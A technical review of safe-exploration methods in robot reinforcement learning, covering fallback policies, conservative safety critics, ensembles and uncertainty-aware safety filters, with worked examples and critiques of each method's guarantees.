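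Such guarantees have been hard to extend to large neural networks. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can certify each exploration step when the model is a table, a linear function or a Gaussian process. Certifying steps is considerably harder with neural networks, because each update during exploration can change the policy's behaviour unpredictably. Dyna-SAuR uses neural networks and expands its trustworthy region in a similar way, but the region grew less clearly for the 17-dimensional walker than for the cart.

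### A fixed policy that circles the boundary

Roknilamouki and colleagues never update the policy while the robot explores. They train it beforehand in a simulator, both to do its task and to collect data near the boundary of the region where the simulator is reliable. Engineers can therefore test the fixed policy's behaviour before the robot uses it, and later use the new data to improve the simulator or a dataset.

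The method needs an uncertainty function U(s) that is never smaller than the true mismatch between the simulator and the real world in state s. The user chooses a moderate level, U_mid, below the level at which the mismatch could cause unrecoverable trouble. The robot should then explore the states where U equals U_mid.

Simply rewarding the robot for being in those states does not work well, because it can reach one of them and stay there. The researchers call this *parking*. Their extra reward depends on the robot's movement d = s′ − s instead:

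r′ = k ⟨∇U(s), d⟩ + (1 − |k|) ⟨W∇U(s), d⟩, with k = tanh(U_mid − U(s))

The gradient ∇U(s) points in the direction of the fastest rise in uncertainty. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the movement goes in the given direction, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the movement goes the opposite way. The factor k is positive on the familiar side of the boundary and negative beyond it, so the first term pulls the robot toward the boundary from both sides. The matrix W rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the boundary, most strongly on the boundary itself, where k is 0.

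For example, suppose U_mid is 1, the gradient has length 2 and points right, and the robot moves 0.1 per step. A step to the right gives a reward of about 0.09 where U is 0.5, and about −0.09 where U is 1.5. On the boundary, a step along it in the favoured direction gives 0.2, while standing still or stepping straight across gives exactly 0. The reward therefore discourages crossing only through the rewards of later steps.

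The first term alone could not keep the robot moving. Along the boundary, U stays constant and the term pays nothing, and over any closed loop its gains and losses cancel apart from a small error due to the size of the steps. In the long run, the policy therefore optimises the task reward plus the reward for movement along the boundary. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that the best policy satisfies

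share of time with |U − U_mid| ≥ ε ≤ (Δr + v_max − v₀ + step error) / (v_max tanh ε)

Δr is the extra task reward per step that this policy earns compared with one that never leaves the boundary. v₀ is the average reward that the second policy earns for moving along the boundary, and v_max is an upper limit on this reward. If Δr and the step error are 0 and v₀ is 90% of v_max, the best policy spends at most 22% of its time in states where U differs from U_mid by 0.5 or more. If v₀ is half of v_max, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the policy. A further result rules out parking for a policy that stays on the boundary, provided that moving along it reduces task reward only slightly.

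Neither result guarantees safety. The bound does not distinguish time on the familiar side of the boundary from time beyond it, and it describes long-run averages inside the simulator. The analysis also assumes that the robot keeps moving among its states forever under every policy, which excludes a fall it cannot recover from. Whether exploration is safe in the real world depends on U and U_mid. Common novelty measures do not automatically provide the upper limit the theory needs, so engineers would have to calibrate them, for example against errors on held-out data.

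The experiments use a point robot in a flat square, with an uncertainty function the researchers wrote by hand. With the task reward off, the robot circled the uncertain region, while a reward just for being near the boundary made it cluster in one place. With the task reward on, the robot first circled and then went to its goal. By the end of training, it spent over three quarters of its time near the boundary and almost always reached the goal. Its rate of unsafe transitions had dropped to zero in all five training runs. The experiments do not test whether the robot's data improves a later model.

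The method also gets harder to use in more dimensions. In a plane, the robot can follow the boundary in only two directions, but in higher dimensions the boundary is a surface with many possible routes, and the choice of W is arbitrary. The robot might then repeat one small loop and leave most of the boundary unexplored. The researchers suggest varying W between runs, but have not tested this.

### Learning to reach goals under a frozen safety policy

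When a robot moves to a new part of a room, the physics of keeping its balance usually stays the same. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use this as prior knowledge. They first train a fallback policy in a simulator, where they can start the robot in any state. A second policy then learns to reach many goal positions while the fallback policy and its critics stay frozen.

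One critic estimates how many steps the fallback policy would need to bring the robot back to a stable state. It predicts a range of outcomes, and the filter uses the average of the worst 10%. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, the fallback policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps. It hands control back when the estimated return to stability after the goal policy's action would take 30 steps or fewer. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth. A separate critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure and also triggers a takeover when the margin is too small.

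The researchers compared the method with a standard goal-reaching algorithm that ignores safety. On the cart, the standard algorithm reached about 98% of the goals and the filtered policy about 70%. In the worst of twelve filtered runs, the robot made 27 mistakes over 500,000 training steps. In a second task with a simulated drone, the worst of nine runs had seven mistakes in a million steps. The policy reached almost as many goals as the standard algorithm there, though with more variation between runs. Some runs in both tasks had no mistakes. These counts exclude the 2 to 2.5 million steps of pretraining.

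Many of the goals the cart missed lay near the ends of its track. The standard algorithm reached nearly all goals, so this looks like the feedback problem. The filter kept the cart away from places it could have visited safely, and the frozen critics couldn't learn from new data that these places were safe. Lowering both thresholds to 30 steps eliminated mistakes in all the cart runs, but the policy then reached very few goals. Raising both to 70 let it reach more goals but caused many more mistakes. On the drone, by contrast, equal thresholds were safest, so the best setting depends on the robot.

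The mistakes on the cart show a different weakness. The fallback policy was already in control during every one, so the filter had intervened too late. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues traced the failures to states that the fallback policy had rarely encountered in training. The safest of four pretrained fallback policies led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst was used in the run with the most. The switching rule may also have contributed. It decides whether to take over by evaluating the fallback policy's own action, so it can let one dangerous action through before intervening, like the state-value filter in the first bag-robot paper.

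### Failure demonstrations for a robot arm

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents FARL, a method for robots that have learned a task from demonstrations and improve through practice. FARL aims to prevent failures that require a person to step in, such as a ball rolling out of reach or a fragile object hitting a wall. Before practice starts, it trains a world model on demonstrations of the task and of failures, and a fallback policy on demonstrations of getting out of risky situations.

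At each step of practice, the world model simulates the task policy a short time ahead and adds up the predicted violations, discounting later ones. If the total is too high, the fallback policy acts instead. Both the world model and the fallback policy stay frozen, because practice yields too few failures to train the fallback policy further. The estimate can still change as the task policy improves, because the world model simulates that policy's actions.

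In four simulated tasks, FARL reduced the number of runs with a failure by 43.6% on average compared with the same training without protection. Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the method. The table shows the average number of failed runs during a million steps of practice:

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a fallback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
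| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Simulating several steps ahead helped most with the rolling ball. In the vase task, FARL's failure count varied so much between training runs that the difference could be due to chance. Hundreds or thousands of failures remain, far too many for fragile objects. FARL had also received 20,000 to 200,000 transitions from failing runs in advance. The researchers generated these by adding noise to the pretrained task policy, so the failures would resemble those the policy was likely to cause during practice.

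A comparison of the two methods on a physical robot arm used 50 practice runs in each of three tasks. The number of failures fell by 73.1%. This count covers individual failing steps rather than failed runs, so it can't be compared directly with the figure from simulation. Before the practice runs, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the robot by remote control to record the demonstrations. These included deliberate failures, which the count leaves out.

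Li and colleagues report that FARL improved performance by an average of 11.3% over its own starting level. By the same measure, the unprotected method improved by about 15%. FARL still ended with clearly higher returns in one task, slightly higher returns in another and about the same in the third, but it had also started higher in all three. The results therefore provide stronger support for the claim that FARL prevents failures than for the claim that it speeds up learning. The paper's theoretical argument for faster learning assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones.

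### Widening the safe region on a schedule

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test for when to intervene, based on how far a walking robot's height and tilt are from those of an upright pose. The task policy controls the robot while it stays within a region around that pose. If the robot leaves the region, a recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it back.

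The region grows at a constant rate throughout training, so the robot gradually gets to practise in states that were out of bounds at first. False alarms caused by too small a region therefore stop once the region has grown enough. Unlike safe-set expansion, this method doesn't require evidence that the next states are safe before adding them. If the region grows too large, the recovery policy intervenes too late.

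PPO, the standard algorithm that SafeExplorer modifies, assumes that the task policy chose every action in the training data. This is false for runs in which the recovery policy sometimes takes over. SafeExplorer therefore excludes the recovery policy's actions from PPO's calculation but still counts the consequences of each intervention. The same update trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on successful interventions.

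The researchers tested three simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant and Go1. They trained each method ten times on each robot:

| Robot | Falls, PPO | Falls, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training counted | Successful recoveries on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold | 97–100% |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold | 70–91% |
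| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold | 97–100% |

SafeExplorer earned at least as much reward as PPO on all three. But training its recovery policy also involved falls. The halved count for Ant implies roughly 18,000 falls during recovery training, about twenty times as many as during the task. These falls matter less if engineers train the recovery policy in a simulator or reuse it for many tasks. On Ant, a method that limits falls without a recovery policy fell about as rarely during training as SafeExplorer, but earned less than half the reward.

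Daneshmand and colleagues measured the *catch rate* in the last column of the table by rerunning the recovery policy from states where a trained task policy had triggered an intervention. This rate matters because a robot may need many rescues. During training on Ant, 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. If each intervention independently had that chance of ending in a fall, the robot would survive ten in a row only about 40% of the time.

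A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, inadequate recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. On Ant, two other methods of learning from the mixed runs, tested with the same recovery policy and intervention rule, each caused over 50,000 falls, more than PPO alone. SafeExplorer did better largely because it imitated only successful rescues. Even without the recovery policy, its final Ant policy fell about a tenth as often as PPO's.

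The researchers recommend measuring the catch rate offline before training on the task, and rejecting recovery policies that score badly. This test is easy to run, but its result depends on the starting states. The rates in the table come from states that a trained task policy had reached, and no such policy exists before training. A recovery policy could do well from the states that engineers think to test and still fail from states that the task policy later reaches.

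### Never visiting unsafe states

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* argues that even a few failures during training are too many. It objects that penalties, limits on average risk and safety critics all still expose the learner to unsafe transitions, and it aims to keep these out of training altogether. The learner trains on experience collected by a *behaviour policy* that stays within a known safe set. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to find something better.

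Their method learns values for the task reward and combines them with the behaviour policy's probabilities. When there are finitely many actions, the new policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, Q is the learned task value, and λ sets how strongly Q counts. An action that π_b never takes has probability zero, however high its estimated value.

Suppose that in cell 3 of the corridor, the behaviour policy steps back or stays with equal probability and never steps forward. The learned values are 0 for stepping back, 1 for staying and, because of an extrapolation error, 10 for stepping forward. With λ = 1, the new policy stays 73% of the time and never steps forward. But if the behaviour policy stepped forward with probability 0.001, the same error would make the new policy step forward 92% of the time. The protection therefore depends on the probability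 being exactly zero, or on the learned values being accurate for actions missing from the safe data.

Engineers have to supply a behaviour policy with this property. In a small environment, they can list the forbidden actions for each state. In larger ones, they can train a network to imitate a reliable controller, or fit a policy to a dataset without unsafe states. All three methods require knowing beforehand where the safe set ends. Fallback records from the corridor would be safe, but not enough for the task. For the policy to include staying in cell 3, the engineers would need a controller that can already stop one step from the edge, or safe records from that cell.

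The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is mainly conceptual, and that in practice the method allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states. For continuous actions, they either add random noise to a controller's output or have a network produce a distribution over actions. Both approaches can give some probability to a dangerous movement. If a noisy controller left the safe set once in 100,000 steps, it would do so about ten times in a million steps of training.

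## Critics trained to overestimate danger

Engineers who can't guarantee that a robot stays inside a known safe set can train a *conservative critic* to overestimate the danger of actions that the data supports poorly. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built one, known as CSC, for robots that learn by trial and error. CSC has no fallback policy and needs only a yes-or-no signal for failure. The researchers accept that a robot with so little information has to fail a few times, and they try to keep the number small.

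### The loss and its reversed sign

For each batch from the replay buffer, CSC adjusts the critic to minimise

α (−E[Q(s, a_π)] + E[Q(s, a_D)]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a_D) − T)²]

Here s is a recorded state, a_D is the action recorded there, and a_π is an action the current task policy would take in the same state. T is the ordinary target for a_D, with the next action taken from the current policy.

The last term is ordinary training toward the target. The first term has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the scores of actions that the policy is likely to take. The second term lowers the scores of actions in the buffer. These effects cancel out for an action that is equally common in the policy and the buffer, but the score rises overall for an action that is common in the policy and rare in the buffer. α sets the strength of this increase.

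The first two terms come from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed for rewards in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The original method lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions to keep a reward learner from overrating them. CSC reverses the sign of both terms because the original sign would make unfamiliar actions look safer to a risk critic than they are. A margin critic, whose high scores mean safety, needs the original sign.

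### What the extra terms do to a single score

Suppose the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In a given state, let π be the probability that the current policy takes an action, and β that action's share of the records. The part of the loss that depends on this entry is then proportional to

−απQ + αβQ + ½β(Q − T)²

At the minimum, the slope with respect to Q is zero, so −απ + αβ + β(Q − T) = 0. Dividing by β gives

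Q = T + α(π/β − 1)

In this example, the policy steps forward or back with probability 0.5 each in one corridor state, while 10% of the buffer's steps from that state are forward and 90% are back. With α = 0.1, the critic's danger estimate rises by 0.1 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.4 for stepping forward and falls by about 0.04 for stepping back. If the state is cell 1, where both steps are safe and have targets of 0, a filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the forward step.

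The score for stepping back fell, so a conservative critic does not overestimate every action. One update can lower a score by up to α. Suppose reckless runs make up most of the buffer, so 90% of the records from cell 3 are steps into the drop, but the policy now takes that step only 1% of the time. The score for stepping into the drop then falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Kumar and colleagues prove their bound only for the average score over the policy's actions. In the example with equal probabilities, that average rises by 0.18. Without the second term, both scores would rise, by 0.5 and 0.06. Kumar and colleagues added the term because it tightens the bound and a reward learner needs only the average, but a safety filter has to judge individual actions.

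The overestimate also accumulates, because the next-action target contains the inflated scores from the next state. In a long corridor with no drop and the same probabilities in every cell, many updates with γ = 0.9 and scores capped at 1 give stepping forward a score of 1 and stepping back a score of 0.74. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reject both actions, although nothing in the corridor is dangerous.

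If an action has no records, β is 0 and only −απQ remains in the loss, which keeps falling as Q grows, so there is no finite solution. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, while CSC caps the critic's output at 1. With fallback records from the corridor, the capped critic would give a risk of 1 both to stepping off the edge and to staying at cell 3, provided that the policy sometimes takes each action. If the policy never takes an unrecorded action, that action's score doesn't appear in the loss and keeps its initial value. The protection therefore depends on which policy supplied the actions for training, and a different task policy may not get it.

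A neural network behaves less predictably than this table. With continuous actions, hardly any action occurs twice, but the network's weights are shared across actions, so records of similar actions help hold a score down. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for offline data, limits the upward push on scores differently. It trains the critic toward a set average cost on unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

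### A bound on the probability of failure

CSC's filter draws up to 100 actions from the task policy and executes the lowest-scoring one. The researchers intend its score to stay below a threshold:

threshold = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous round)

χ is the probability of failure per run that the user accepts. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. If more than 3% of the runs failed, it is negative and no action can pass. The robot then still executes the lowest-scoring action it has drawn. A penalty also trains the task policy to avoid high-risk actions, and a limit δ keeps each update from changing the policy too much. The measure of change is the KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.

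Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the updated policy satisfies

probability of failure ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γM/(1 − γ)²

| Term | Meaning | Value at their settings |
|---|---|---|
| χ | Accepted probability of failure | 0.03 |
| ζ | Sampling error in the measured failure rate | Shrinks with more runs |
| Δ/(1 − γ) | Credit for the critic's average overestimate Δ | At most 200 |
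| √(2δ) γM/(1 − γ)² | Allowance for the change of policy | Up to 2,800 |

M is the largest difference, in any state, between the average risks of the new and old policies' actions. Nobody can calculate it before the update, so the researchers use its upper limit of 2. With δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800, and Δ would have to exceed 28 to cancel it. But if risks lie between 0 and 1, Δ cannot exceed 2. In practice M may be far smaller than 2, but even M = 0.001 would make the last term 1.4. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound provides no useful guarantee at the experiments' settings.

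The proof also relies on assumptions that a neural critic may not meet. It requires every executed action to pass the threshold, which fails whenever the robot falls back on the lowest-scoring action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training. The proof also requires Δ to be positive. Kumar and colleagues extend their analysis to some idealised networks, but a real network can start out underestimating danger in the states that the robot visits first. The limit on policy changes is the easiest assumption to satisfy, since the computer can estimate each change and cancel updates that are too large.

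### How fast the policy learns

A second theorem concerns reward. After N updates with learning rate η, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return is at most

log|A|/(ηN) + 1/((1 − γ)²N) + K(λ₁ + … + λ_N)/(ηN)

|A| is the number of actions, and λ is the weight of the safety penalty at each update. The first two terms also appear in the analysis of ordinary policy learning, and the third is the price of safety. If the sum of the weights stays below a fixed limit, the whole gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it would without the safety constraint. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that safety slows learning only mildly.

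K can be as large as (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 5,600 at their settings, so "mildly" describes the rate and not the size of the bound. The researchers argue that the sum of the weights is limited because the weights keep decreasing, but that doesn't follow. If the weights fell from 1 toward 0.5, their sum would grow by at least 0.5 with every update, and the third term would never vanish.

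In both theorems, a larger overestimate Δ improves the bound. Taken literally, they imply that the most pessimistic critic would give the most safety and the fastest learning of the task. But the theorems leave out pessimism's main drawback. The researchers note in an appendix that heavy overestimation would halt the robot, because no action would pass the filter. The cap of 100 draws prevents this.

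Their third theorem shows that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over the rounds of training, the total number of failures grows no faster than √(|S||A|n), where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and n the number of recorded steps. Quadrupling the number of steps would at most double this bound. For a robot with continuous states and actions, |S||A| is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

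### The original experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues presented CSC at the ICLR conference in 2021, and its experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used five simulated tasks:

- A point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. The point robot died after spending 25 steps in traps.
- A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it, and in another task without pushing it over a boundary.
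- A four-legged robot that could already stand had to learn to walk without falling.

The researchers compared CSC with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimization (CPO), and a safety critic made of 20 networks. They trained each method four times per task. CSC had clearly fewer failures during training and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO and the 20-network critic also reached failure rates close to zero, but later. The paper reports up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, but it plots its results without giving a figure for each task.

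Even with χ set to 0, the robots failed often at first. The average failure rate took about 500 runs to drop below the chosen threshold, and stricter thresholds slowed learning.

None of these comparisons keeps CSC's filter and removes only the two conservative terms, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from pessimism. The researchers tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, which is surprising because in the table α multiplies the whole shift. But with a threshold as low as 0.0003, the filter may have picked the lowest-scoring of 100 candidates most of the time. The order of the scores would then matter more than their level, and drawing 100 candidates might explain much of the benefit.

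In another test on the car task, the researchers put 1,000 labelled transitions into each method's replay buffer before training. All the methods then failed less often, and CSC improved especially clearly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues credit CSC's conservative training, which suits offline data. But the labels also marked whether the car was inside a trap, so training began with information about where some of the danger was. A signal for death alone would have revealed this much later.

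### Later comparisons

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used CSC as a baseline in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, testing it on two Safety Gym tasks where a point robot has to reach goals or press buttons. Over two million steps, CSC kept to the cost limit better than CVPO, another safe learning method, but did worse at the tasks themselves. They also varied the priority each method gave to safety in a hand-manipulation task and a walking task. For every method, including CSC, fewer failures came with worse task performance.

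Their remedy was to train a second network on the robot's whole history to predict how many steps usually separate a state from an unsafe one, and to give the policy this prediction as an extra input. With it, CSC learned the two Safety Gym tasks considerably faster. However, the prediction makes a state look safe when danger is unavoidable but still many steps away.

Mani and colleagues illustrate how overestimating risk can keep an agent from exploring, using a small island where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. An ordinary learner fell in a few times, then rated every cell as bad and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When given each cell's distance from the water, it explored much more of the island and learned the best route. A critic that overestimates risk everywhere could cause the same behaviour, although the ordinary learner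 had no conservative critic.

There is still a good reason to raise risk estimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost estimates of two standard methods with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 runs. The critics consistently underestimated the cost during training, which is another form of the actor problem described earlier. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds that a reward critic's errors do no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that scores too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. According to that paper, conservative Q-learning reduces this error but produces worse policies.

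Gao and colleagues therefore raise the cost only near unsafe states that the robot has already visited. Their method, MICE, stores these states and adds a cost based on the current state's similarity to the nearest ones. Similarity falls from 1 for an identical state to 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the extra cost is quite local. The extra cost also shrinks when the critic's estimate exceeds the cost measured in recent runs. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations at similar task performance. MICE adds caution where the robot has already met danger, rather than where it has little experience, as CSC does. In the corridor, MICE could therefore help prevent another fall only after the robot had fallen once.

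Pessimism can also be built into the policy update. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) first change the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that worsens its performance, then calculate the update from there. In a simplified analysis, this gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to actions already known to be safe. They report fewer failures and better task performance than with existing methods. Applying the technique to the policy mattered more than applying it to the critic.

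The right amount of pessimism is hard to set in advance. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tested SPiDR, which uses a pessimism penalty to move policies safely from a simulator to the real task. SPiDR stayed safe in every environment, but it needed a different penalty for each. The paper's own method, Dejavu, tests new policies on data from the real task before adopting them. It earned more reward than SPiDR and needed no such tuning.

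### Can pessimism replace data?

The main objection to conservative critics is that they add caution but no information about danger. The shift α(π/β − 1) depends only on how likely an action is under the policy and in the buffer, not on what it leads to. If staying at cell 3 and stepping off the edge are equally rare in the data and equally likely under the policy, both scores rise by the same amount. Conservative training also can't distinguish between the two corridors with identical records. CCAC deliberately overestimates danger, but it did not stay safe when Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data.

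*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that pessimism suits a learner with a fixed dataset, which should avoid actions the data covers poorly even though some of them may be good. A learner that can collect data usually seeks out uncertain actions instead. CSC uses pessimism even though its robot can collect data.

As the robot records an unfamiliar action more often, β rises and the overestimate shrinks without any change to α, but the filter can prevent this by blocking the action. Suppose the earlier example had 10 steps forward among 100 records. Three more steps forward would reduce the shift from 0.4 to just under 0.3, and the filter would then allow the action, but it blocks those three steps. If the policy keeps proposing steps forward and the robot steps back 100 times instead, the share of forward steps falls to 5% and the shift rises to 0.9. The critic then overestimates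 the danger even more, which is a stronger form of the persistent false alarms described earlier.

The reply works better if something other than the conservative critic decides where to collect data. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the robot executes only plans that are safe under every model of its movements that still fits the data, but it uses an optimistic plan under one of those models to choose which informative states to aim for. It either reaches those states and learns something there, or ends up elsewhere, which shows that the model was wrong.

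*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) combines a conservative cost critic with exploration that seeks high rewards within a cost limit. In simulated navigation and driving, the method learned from relatively little data and controlled the cost incurred while collecting it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a separate exploration policy, because its cautious learner explored too little. That policy uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so it may try a dangerous action that the critic has little data on.

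Even a good division of work leaves some safe behaviour undiscovered. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* points out that the safe policies may form separate groups, in which case a robot that executes only safe policies can't get from one to another. For example, if the corridor continued beyond a gap that the robot could jump only at full speed, a robot that only stepped carefully would never discover that it could make the jump.

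## Critics that estimate their own uncertainty

A conservative critic adds caution wherever the policy acts differently from the data, even if its estimate there is accurate. Other methods try to measure how uncertain each estimate is and add caution only where the uncertainty is high. They have to distinguish uncertainty due to missing data from randomness in the environment, because the two require different responses.

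Suppose cell 3 of the corridor is icy, and a robot that tries to stay there slides into the drop one time in twenty. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. A thousand records would give a good estimate of the rate, but nobody could predict the outcome of the next attempt. The step forward from cell 3 always ends in the drop, so it involves no randomness. The uncertainty about it is epistemic, which means it comes from missing data. The fallback records don't contain the step, and a single trial would show where it leads. A filter can compare the known risk of staying on the ice with its threshold, but it has only a guess for the risk of stepping forward.

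### What an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. Training pulls the networks toward the same answer where records are plentiful, but each network extrapolates differently where there are none, so their answers there tend to spread out. The spread therefore measures how much a score depends on something other than the data, but not how far the scores are from the truth.

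The table shows four risk critics at cell 3 of the ordinary corridor, without ice. The last two rows show two possible results of the same training.

| Action at cell 3 | Scores of the four critics | Average | Highest | Highest minus lowest | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back (recorded) | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Forward (unrecorded), critics disagree | 0.05, 0.60, 0.20, 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
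| Forward (unrecorded), critics agree | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

When cost critics disagree about an action, their average score can fall below a safety threshold of 0.5 even though the highest score is above it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and computes each training target from the higher score of two critics drawn at random, so that one critic's underestimate is less likely to make an action look safe. The paper describes this method as a heuristic.

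In the last row, all four critics agree and are wrong, so taking the highest score changes nothing. Fallback records make this result rather likely, because a critic that always outputs 0 fits them perfectly.

A distributional critic predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of one average. On the icy cell, staying once and then retreating has an outcome of 0.9 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.045, but the average of the worst 10% of cases is 0.45, which is useful for judging the risk of rare accidents. The width of this range reflects randomness, so more data would not narrow it.

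A distributional critic's range also doesn't show where data is missing. For the unrecorded step forward, the critic still produces a range by extrapolating from the recorded actions. Since all the fallback outcomes were 0, this range may be a narrow band at 0, just like the range for a safe action with a thousand records. With several distributional critics, each one's range reflects randomness, and the differences between them reflect missing data. Li and Kooij use critics of this type, which predict quantiles of the cost, to guide exploration.

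### The car that jumped out of the hazard

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a gap in a world model's data can hide a danger. A simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the recordings never show it entering the rectangle. When the car drove into the rectangle in the world model's predictions, it jumped to a safe position somewhere else. A critic trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

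The position after the jump looks perfectly ordinary, so checking the predicted state alone would find nothing wrong. UNISafe, their extension of the original latent safety filter, therefore checks the transition, that is, the current latent state together with the proposed action. The world model stays as it is, and a separate ensemble of five or ten small networks learns to predict its next latent state. Each network outputs a mean and a spread. UNISafe calculates a disagreement score, known as the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

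u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Averaging the distributions gives a mixture that is wide if the individual predictions are wide or if they lie far apart. Subtracting the average width of the individual predictions leaves mainly the distance between them. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance d apart, the score is

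u = −ln[(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))/2]

With d = 4 and σ = 1, u is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. With the same distance but σ = 5, u is only 0.08, because the two predictions largely overlap. If every network had learned the same rate of sliding on the ice, u would be 0 there.

Using a separate ensemble takes less computation than training several large world models, and it also worked better in the researchers' tests. The disadvantage is that the places where the small networks disagree may not be the places where the world model is wrong.

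### Setting the threshold

UNISafe counts a transition as unfamiliar when its score exceeds a threshold ε. Seo and colleagues set ε using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that derives a threshold from the scores of held-out examples. In their simulated block task, they set aside 100 recorded runs. For each run, they found the score that 95% of its steps did not exceed, and they took the 96th smallest of these 100 values as ε. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will score no higher than ε.

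This guarantee limits how often UNISafe mistakes a familiar step for an unfamiliar one, but it does not cover how many unfamiliar hazards UNISafe detects. A score that ignored the robot and drew a random number between 0 and 1 at each step would get the same guarantee. Calibration would put ε somewhere above 0.95, and at least 95% of fatal steps would also pass as familiar. A guarantee about detecting unfamiliar hazards would need labelled examples of them for calibration, which the researchers point out are unavailable by definition, so any ability to detect these hazards has to come from the ensemble.

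The guarantee also covers only runs that resemble the recordings, and a filter changes the runs when it intervenes. Seo and colleagues warn that the world model's prediction may be wrong even for familiar transitions.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

UNISafe combines the disagreement score with the learned distance to failure l:

l_new = min{l, κ(ε − u)}

κ is a positive constant. If a state looks safe, with l = 0.6, but the transition into it has u = 0.8 while ε is 0.5, then for κ = 1 the new distance is −0.3, and the state counts as a failure. Dyna-SAuR does much the same with measured states, whereas UNISafe works with camera images. The usual margin recursion then spreads the information backward, so the critic also marks states from which the robot can no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition. The fallback policy learns from the same distances and therefore tends to choose familiar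 actions.

While the robot is working, the fallback policy takes over if the proposed action's disagreement score is above ε or the predicted next state's safety value is too low. If the fallback action also scores above ε, the robot halts and a person has to help. The robot kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the block it had to pull out, but halted when the images looked very different from the training data. Halting is a reasonable last resort for an arm beside a tower of blocks, but it would not help a fast-moving car.

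### What UNISafe prevented

One test with the simulated car used 1,000 recorded runs, none of which entered the forbidden area. UNISafe's critic still scored only 5% of the unsafe states as safe, and 7% of the safe states as unsafe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states scored as safe to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states scored as unsafe to 15%. When the disagreement score was replaced with an estimate of how common each predicted state was, the critic missed 44% of the unsafe states, which is consistent with the jumping car example.

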